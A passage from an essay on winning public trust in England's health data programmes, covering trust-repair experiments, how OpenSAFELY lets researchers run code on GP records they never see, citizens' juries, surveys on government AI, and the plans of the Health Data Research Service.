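An easier opt-out helps people who want to leave a data programme. Most people stay, often without having made a choice, and they depend on the operator to behave better than the last one did. An operator that wants their trust can apologise, change the rules or let outsiders check its work. Which of these helps depends partly on what people think went wrong.

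### Repairing trust after mistakes and after dishonesty

Psychologists who study trust repair distinguish failures of competence, where someone tried to do the right thing and did it badly, from failures of integrity, where someone knowingly did wrong. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues asked people to imagine hiring an accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. In it, the candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a former client. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had broken them on purpose to please the client. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

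An apology repaired more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial repaired more when the accusation was dishonesty. Kim's explanation is that people will excuse one mistake by a capable person, but take one dishonest act as strong evidence of a dishonest character. Admitting to dishonesty therefore loses more trust than the apology regains.

Denial is still a bad strategy for a public body. When Kim's team later showed participants evidence of guilt, a candidate who had apologised kept more trust than one who had denied guilt. English public bodies must answer freedom of information requests, so a false denial may soon be exposed.

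Lying makes trust much harder to regain. In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues had people play a money game over several rounds. A player could pass money to a partner, who received a larger sum and decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner's moves, so that the partner kept everything at first and later shared fairly. Players came to trust the partner again if the partner had only been selfish, but if the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and several rounds of good behaviour.

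Penalties and new controls can help too. Kurt Dirks and colleagues reported in 2011 that both worked to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance, and that people gave these signs more weight after a failure of competence. In Japanese experiments published in 2005, Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe described a company that accepted monitoring and penalties after a scandal. People trusted the company more if it had volunteered for these measures than if it had been forced to accept them. A government that concedes an independent monitor only after a long fight may therefore regain little trust, even if the monitor works just as well.

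In most of these studies, participants judged one person or an invented company in a single session. The findings also rest on the assumption that everyone agrees what kind of failure took place. In 2026, NHS England apologised for wrongly describing Palantir's access to identifiable records. It was apologising for a mistake, which did not answer critics who thought it had dishonestly hidden the access.

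Trust repair also does not cover people who understood a programme and disliked its purpose. A patient who objected to care.data because companies could use her records wanted different terms and had no mistake to forgive.

### How OpenSAFELY works

OpenSAFELY is the leading English example of changing the terms on which researchers use patient data. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it with NHS England in 2020 to study COVID-19 in GP records. In an ordinary secure data environment, approved researchers log in and work directly with de-identified records, whereas in OpenSAFELY they never see the records.

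Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a blood pressure drug makes older people more likely to fall. She uses a query language called ehrQL to specify which patients and which facts about them she needs. The platform gives her dummy data, which have the same layout as the real records but describe invented patients. She writes her analysis and corrects it until it runs on the dummy data.

She then submits the code, and the platform runs it automatically on the real records, which stay in the systems of the two companies that supply most GP software. Staff check the resulting tables for anything that might identify a patient before she receives them. The platform also publishes the code and a log of what has run, so anyone with the skill can see what she asked. The list of projects allowed to use data on opt-outs is also part of the public code, according to OpenSAFELY's *National data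 opt-outs*. A second developer has to approve any change to the list, and the change then appears in the public log.

During the care.data years, reviewers of old hospital data releases sometimes could not establish who had received a file. OpenSAFELY's design addresses this problem by letting only checked results leave the system and recording each use without relying on anyone to file paperwork.

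GP practices also have more control than they did over the COVID-19 collection. According to *OpenSAFELY expansion action required*, advice from Lincolnshire LMC, a local doctors' committee, the practice remains the data controller and NHS England controls only the results. The law requires practices to switch on access for researchers. If a practice fails to do so, it breaks that legal duty, but researchers still cannot query its data.

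### Approval beyond COVID-19

Doctors' bodies asked for OpenSAFELY to be used more widely. The BMA wrote to the health secretary in summer 2022 to support it. In September 2023 the Joint GP IT Committee (2023), which later objected to Foresight, backed its use for research, clinical audit and health surveillance beyond COVID-19. The committee was also willing for it to be used later for direct care and for planning services. In a later letter, the committee listed conditions for its support, including review by a research ethics committee and respect for opt-outs, and noted that both doctors' bodies would have seats on the group overseeing the service.

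The government took a while to act on this support. NHS England's letter to practices, *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (July 2025), announced the legal directions for a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027. By the time of the announcement, the platform had supported 195 projects, according to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*. Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) invited the first applications for research beyond COVID-19, with a deadline of 30 April. The institute checks that each application is complete and feasible, and NHS England decides whether to approve it. A project costs £25,000.

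More than three years passed between the BMA's letter and the first applications, although the profession was in favour throughout. Gaining doctors' support evidently does not remove the other causes of delay.

The best evidence of public support comes from three citizens' juries in 2021, in which small groups of people heard from expert witnesses, discussed the evidence and gave a verdict. Health Innovation Manchester reported that each jury spent 36 hours over eight days on three data schemes from the pandemic. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* found that 77% of jurors were very much in support of introducing OpenSAFELY, compared with 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, which Palantir worked on. At the end, 87% wanted OpenSAFELY to continue after the pandemic, according to OpenSAFELY's *Patient, Public, and Professional Involvement and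 Engagement*.

The gap of 39 points is large, but OpenSAFELY's design may not explain all of it. The two schemes also differed in purpose and in who ran them, and jurors complained that they could find out too little about the Data Store. The jurors had also spent eight days hearing about the schemes, so their views may differ from those of most people in England. medConfidential's support is striking because the group opposes so many other uses of patient data. OpenSAFELY attributes this support to changes it made to the platform in response to the group's criticisms, and outsiders can check those changes.

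OpenSAFELY still faces some of the questions that troubled its predecessors. In June 2026 its GP advisers were still working out which commercial projects to accept, including company-sponsored studies (NHS England, *PAG minutes 23rd June 2026*, 2026). The method also suits some kinds of research better than others, because staff can read through a table of results before releasing it but cannot check a trained model like Foresight in the same way. A general AI model would probably have to stay inside the environment after training, and someone would still have to decide who could use it there.

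### Two experiments on government AI

OpenSAFELY's supporters emphasise control, while ministers more often talk about efficiency. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how 1,198 people in the UK react to both. Participants read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In each, either officials did the work, or AI did the routine part and brought clear benefits. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph about one risk.

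| What participants read | Felt loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI helps, with clear benefits | about 4.50 |
| The same, but government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but made people feel slightly less in control. When participants read about a risk as well as the same benefits, trust fell below the level for officials working alone. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

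The result suggests that promises of efficiency give a programme only fragile support. But none of the risk paragraphs offered a remedy, so Wuttke and colleagues cannot tell us whether a right of appeal or a way to replace the supplier would have restored trust. Also, no participants read about officials whose decisions were hard to challenge, so some of the drop may be a reaction to unaccountable government, whether or not it uses AI.

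In an American experiment that varied the institution instead, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022 (*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*). Participants read that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or look for misconduct by officers. Half also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use it fully.

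People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to let the sheriff have their personal data, by 0.12 points. Support for the plan was lukewarm for both agencies and hardly differed between them. Neither the tool's purpose nor the warning about resources made an overall difference.

The last finding suggests that public opinion may not screen out badly prepared projects, since an agency that admitted it was not ready lost no measurable support. The preference for the sheriff is harder to apply to England because it depended on respondents' politics. Republicans trusted the sheriff much more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Still, the preference fits with the idea that people judge an AI system partly by who runs it, and a regional health body might start with more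 trust than a national one.

### Six measures and what they change

Programmes can also adopt specific rules, most of which researchers have tested only indirectly.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence that it wins acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of data uses | Outsiders can compare each use with the promises | Jurors ask for openness; no count of its effect on refusals |
| Overseer able to stop a project | The operator no longer has the last word | Indirect, from experiments on monitoring |
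| Citizens' jury whose advice binds | Informed members of the public set some terms | None from the English juries, which only advised |
| Legal limits on purposes and customers | Later managers cannot widen the use on their own | Australia tightened its law and kept about 90% of people |
| Supplier exit terms | The operator can replace a company | People dislike dependence on AI; nobody has tested the remedy |
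| Sharing of benefits | Companies pay or return something of value | What people say in consultations |

A public register can damage trust at first. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on research using identifiable records, publishes its minutes and a list of requests, according to *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?*. Campaigners used similar minutes to argue that doctors had never discussed Foresight. But a register, like regular audits, can make claims of good conduct more convincing.

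In the earlier example, a patient thought an untrustworthy operator had a 20% chance of a scandal each year and a trustworthy one 4%, so it took nine clean years to restore her confidence in the operator to 80%. Suppose a register and regular audits raised the untrustworthy operator's chance to 50%. Each clean year would then multiply her odds that the operator was trustworthy by 96 ÷ 50, or 1.92. Those odds were 0.8 to 1 just after the scandal, and three clean years would raise them to 5.7 to 1, a confidence of 85%. Monitoring would have cut the recovery from nine years to three, provided she believed that it worked.

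England has several bodies that can advise against a use of data, but few outside the operator can forbid one. The National Data Guardian wrote to the minister about trust in the Federated Data Platform on 12 October 2026 (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). The advice did not bind ministers, who extended Palantir's contract five weeks later. Having a person check each decision reassured people in the experiments on spillover, but it is a weaker safeguard than a body that can halt the whole system.

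Limits that Parliament writes into law last longer than promises. The Health Bill now before Parliament would create a single patient record for everyone in England. PoliticsHome's opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argues that the bill should set out patients' rights. Ali worries that the government's plans will move control of GP records from clinicians to politicians, which would make legal limits more important.

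Exit terms address the fear of dependence that Wuttke and colleagues found. A contract can require a supplier to support a handover, as Palantir's does, but this does not remove lock-in. OpenSAFELY's developers give their code away, so another organisation could take over the platform without buying it. The new operator would still need the cooperation of the companies that hold the GP records.

### What juries can decide

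The government has consulted the public about health data on a much larger scale since care.data. NHS England says that in early 2024 it and the health department hired a research agency, Thinks Insight & Strategy, to run a national programme of deliberation. *National public engagement in the use of health and care data* reports that thousands of people had taken part by 2026. The first phase covered who should have access to data and the wording of a "Data Pact" between the NHS and the public. The second covered the single patient record and the use of GP data for planning and research.

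The third phase was about opt-outs. In its report on that phase, *Cohort 3*, NHS England, which runs the national opt-out, acknowledges that the present system is complex and potentially confusing, and that it is unclear whether it works as people expect.

People who deliberate about data sharing often become more favourable towards it. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, jurors spent three days considering how much control patients should have, and many, though not all, became less sceptical about sharing data. They concluded that one person's right to privacy should not prevent research that could help patients in general, but that patients should hear about any such scheme and be able to opt out.

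Jurors can also set limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022), based on juries that met during the pandemic, reports that jurors did not want technologies to profile people or predict their behaviour. That limit might allow a model that forecasts heart attacks but not one that forecasts which patients will miss appointments. Foresight's developers could have used such guidance before they chose their training data.

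Whoever picks the witnesses for a jury may be able to steer its verdict. *Commercial use of health data* describes two four-day juries, in Manchester and York, that heard the same experts a week apart. If two such juries agree, the result probably doesn't depend on a few persuasive jurors, but it could still depend on the experts. Giving the second jury different experts would be a better test.

None of these exercises bound the government. Making a jury's advice binding would give people more reason to take part and make it harder for officials to ignore an awkward answer. But a few dozen unelected people would then be deciding for 57 million. The National Data Guardian drew a different lesson from the 2021 juries, judging by the headline of Computing's *Experts, not MPs, should assess NHS data sharing*. A reasonable compromise would be for ministers to promise in advance either to follow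 a jury's advice on one defined question, such as whether companies may train models on GP records, or to explain to Parliament why they had not.

### The Health Data Research Service

The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is the first big chance to see whether England has learned from its earlier data programmes. The government set it up in 2025 as a company it owns, to give approved researchers one place to apply for health data from across the UK. It has £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity, over five years. HDRS had nine staff when its chair, Nicola Blackwood, and chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, described their plans to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026, transcript).

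Blackwood and Ivarsson want GP records, linked to hospital, prescribing and death records, to be the core of the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). Most of the data would stay where they are, because Blackwood accepted that people are uncomfortable with one organisation holding everything. England already has 11 regional secure data environments, and HDRS plans to connect them and make their rules more consistent. Ivarsson compared this arrangement to a reading library, where researchers come to the data, rather than a lending library, where they take copies away.

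HDRS will allow AI training on the same terms. Developers will have to work inside a secure environment, HDRS will audit what they do, and staff will review anything they want to take out. Blackwood, who also chaired Genomics England, gave examples of AI it had helped to develop safely, including a tool for identifying cancers with particular genetic faults. The comparison is limited because Genomics England's participants had mostly agreed to research, while HDRS will start with the de-identified records of people who have not been asked.

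| Earlier failure | HDRS's position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies of hospital data went to outside bodies (care.data) | Researchers work inside secure environments |
| Patients heard late or not at all (care.data and the 2021 plan) | Ivarsson wants people to make an "informed opt-out", but gave no plan to notify everyone |
| Doctors learned of an AI project from its launch (Foresight) | Talks with GPs under way; control of GP data undecided |
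| Commercial terms were unclear (care.data) | Companies will pay; prices and rights to inventions undecided |
| Researchers' own board approved projects (Foresight) | Advisory committees for patients and experts; no outside body with a veto described |

HDRS has addressed the technical failures much better than the political ones. Its legal powers were also unsettled. When a peer asked whether it could overcome the duplicated approvals that slow researchers down, Ivarsson said it had a mandate to recommend changes. HDRS was still discussing with the government whether it would control GP data in place of more than 6,000 practices.

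HDRS's funding creates another problem, because an organisation that needs paying customers will have a reason to approve their applications. HDRS is supposed to support itself by about 2030, mainly by charging for its services. Replacing its present funding, which averages £120 million a year, would take 4,800 projects a year at OpenSAFELY's price of £25,000. The number could be lower, since running costs may well fall once HDRS has been built and companies could pay much more per project. Ivarsson said the public largely accepts commercial use if it serves the public good and brings value back to the health system, so people will want to see both.

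Understanding Patient Data welcomed the plan for HDRS and said that people tend to support such uses of data when there are clear safeguards, openness about decisions and visible public involvement. In *HDRS could be good* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential asks for an opt-out that actually covers research and planning. The two groups often differ in tone, but HDRS could satisfy both.

The service has begun funding research. On 6 December 2026, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* announced £7.2 million for 11 projects, including one that links 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records and another that joins up data from 14 hospitals that treat children. These are sensible choices for winning acceptance, since most people can see the point of them. In the same announcement, the minister, James Frith, called health data "one of our nation's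 great renewable resources". Some of the people who refused care.data had objected to that way of talking about their records.

### Acceptance that nobody has earned

These measures can win trust that the operator does not deserve, which Onora O'Neill warned against. In experiments, apologies raised trust even when nothing else had changed, and an operator could put only its easiest questions to a jury. medConfidential objects that if what an organisation says is unreliable, its assurances about safety and openness are irrelevant because they may not be true.

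Defenders of oversight can answer that some measures work even if the operator is dishonest. Patients do not have to believe what NHS England says about itself if a separate body can inspect a project and stop it. That body would need access to the full plans, funding that does not depend on how many projects it approves, and members whom the operator cannot dismiss. HDRS's advisory committees and NHS England's advisory group do not meet this standard, although NHS England's group declined to support most of the projects it reviewed after the Foresight dispute.

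Outsiders could judge an oversight body by its decisions. If it never refused an application, applicants might have learned what was acceptable and dropped their worst ideas, or the body might be approving everything it received. Publishing the first version of each application beside the approved one would help outsiders tell which, by showing what the body had made applicants change.

An overseer with the power to refuse projects can block good research, and patients who might have benefited will rarely know. It may also refuse a project for reasons most patients would reject. These risks are a stronger argument for requiring the overseer to publish its reasons and allowing appeals to a court or tribunal than for leaving the decision with the organisation that wants to use the data.
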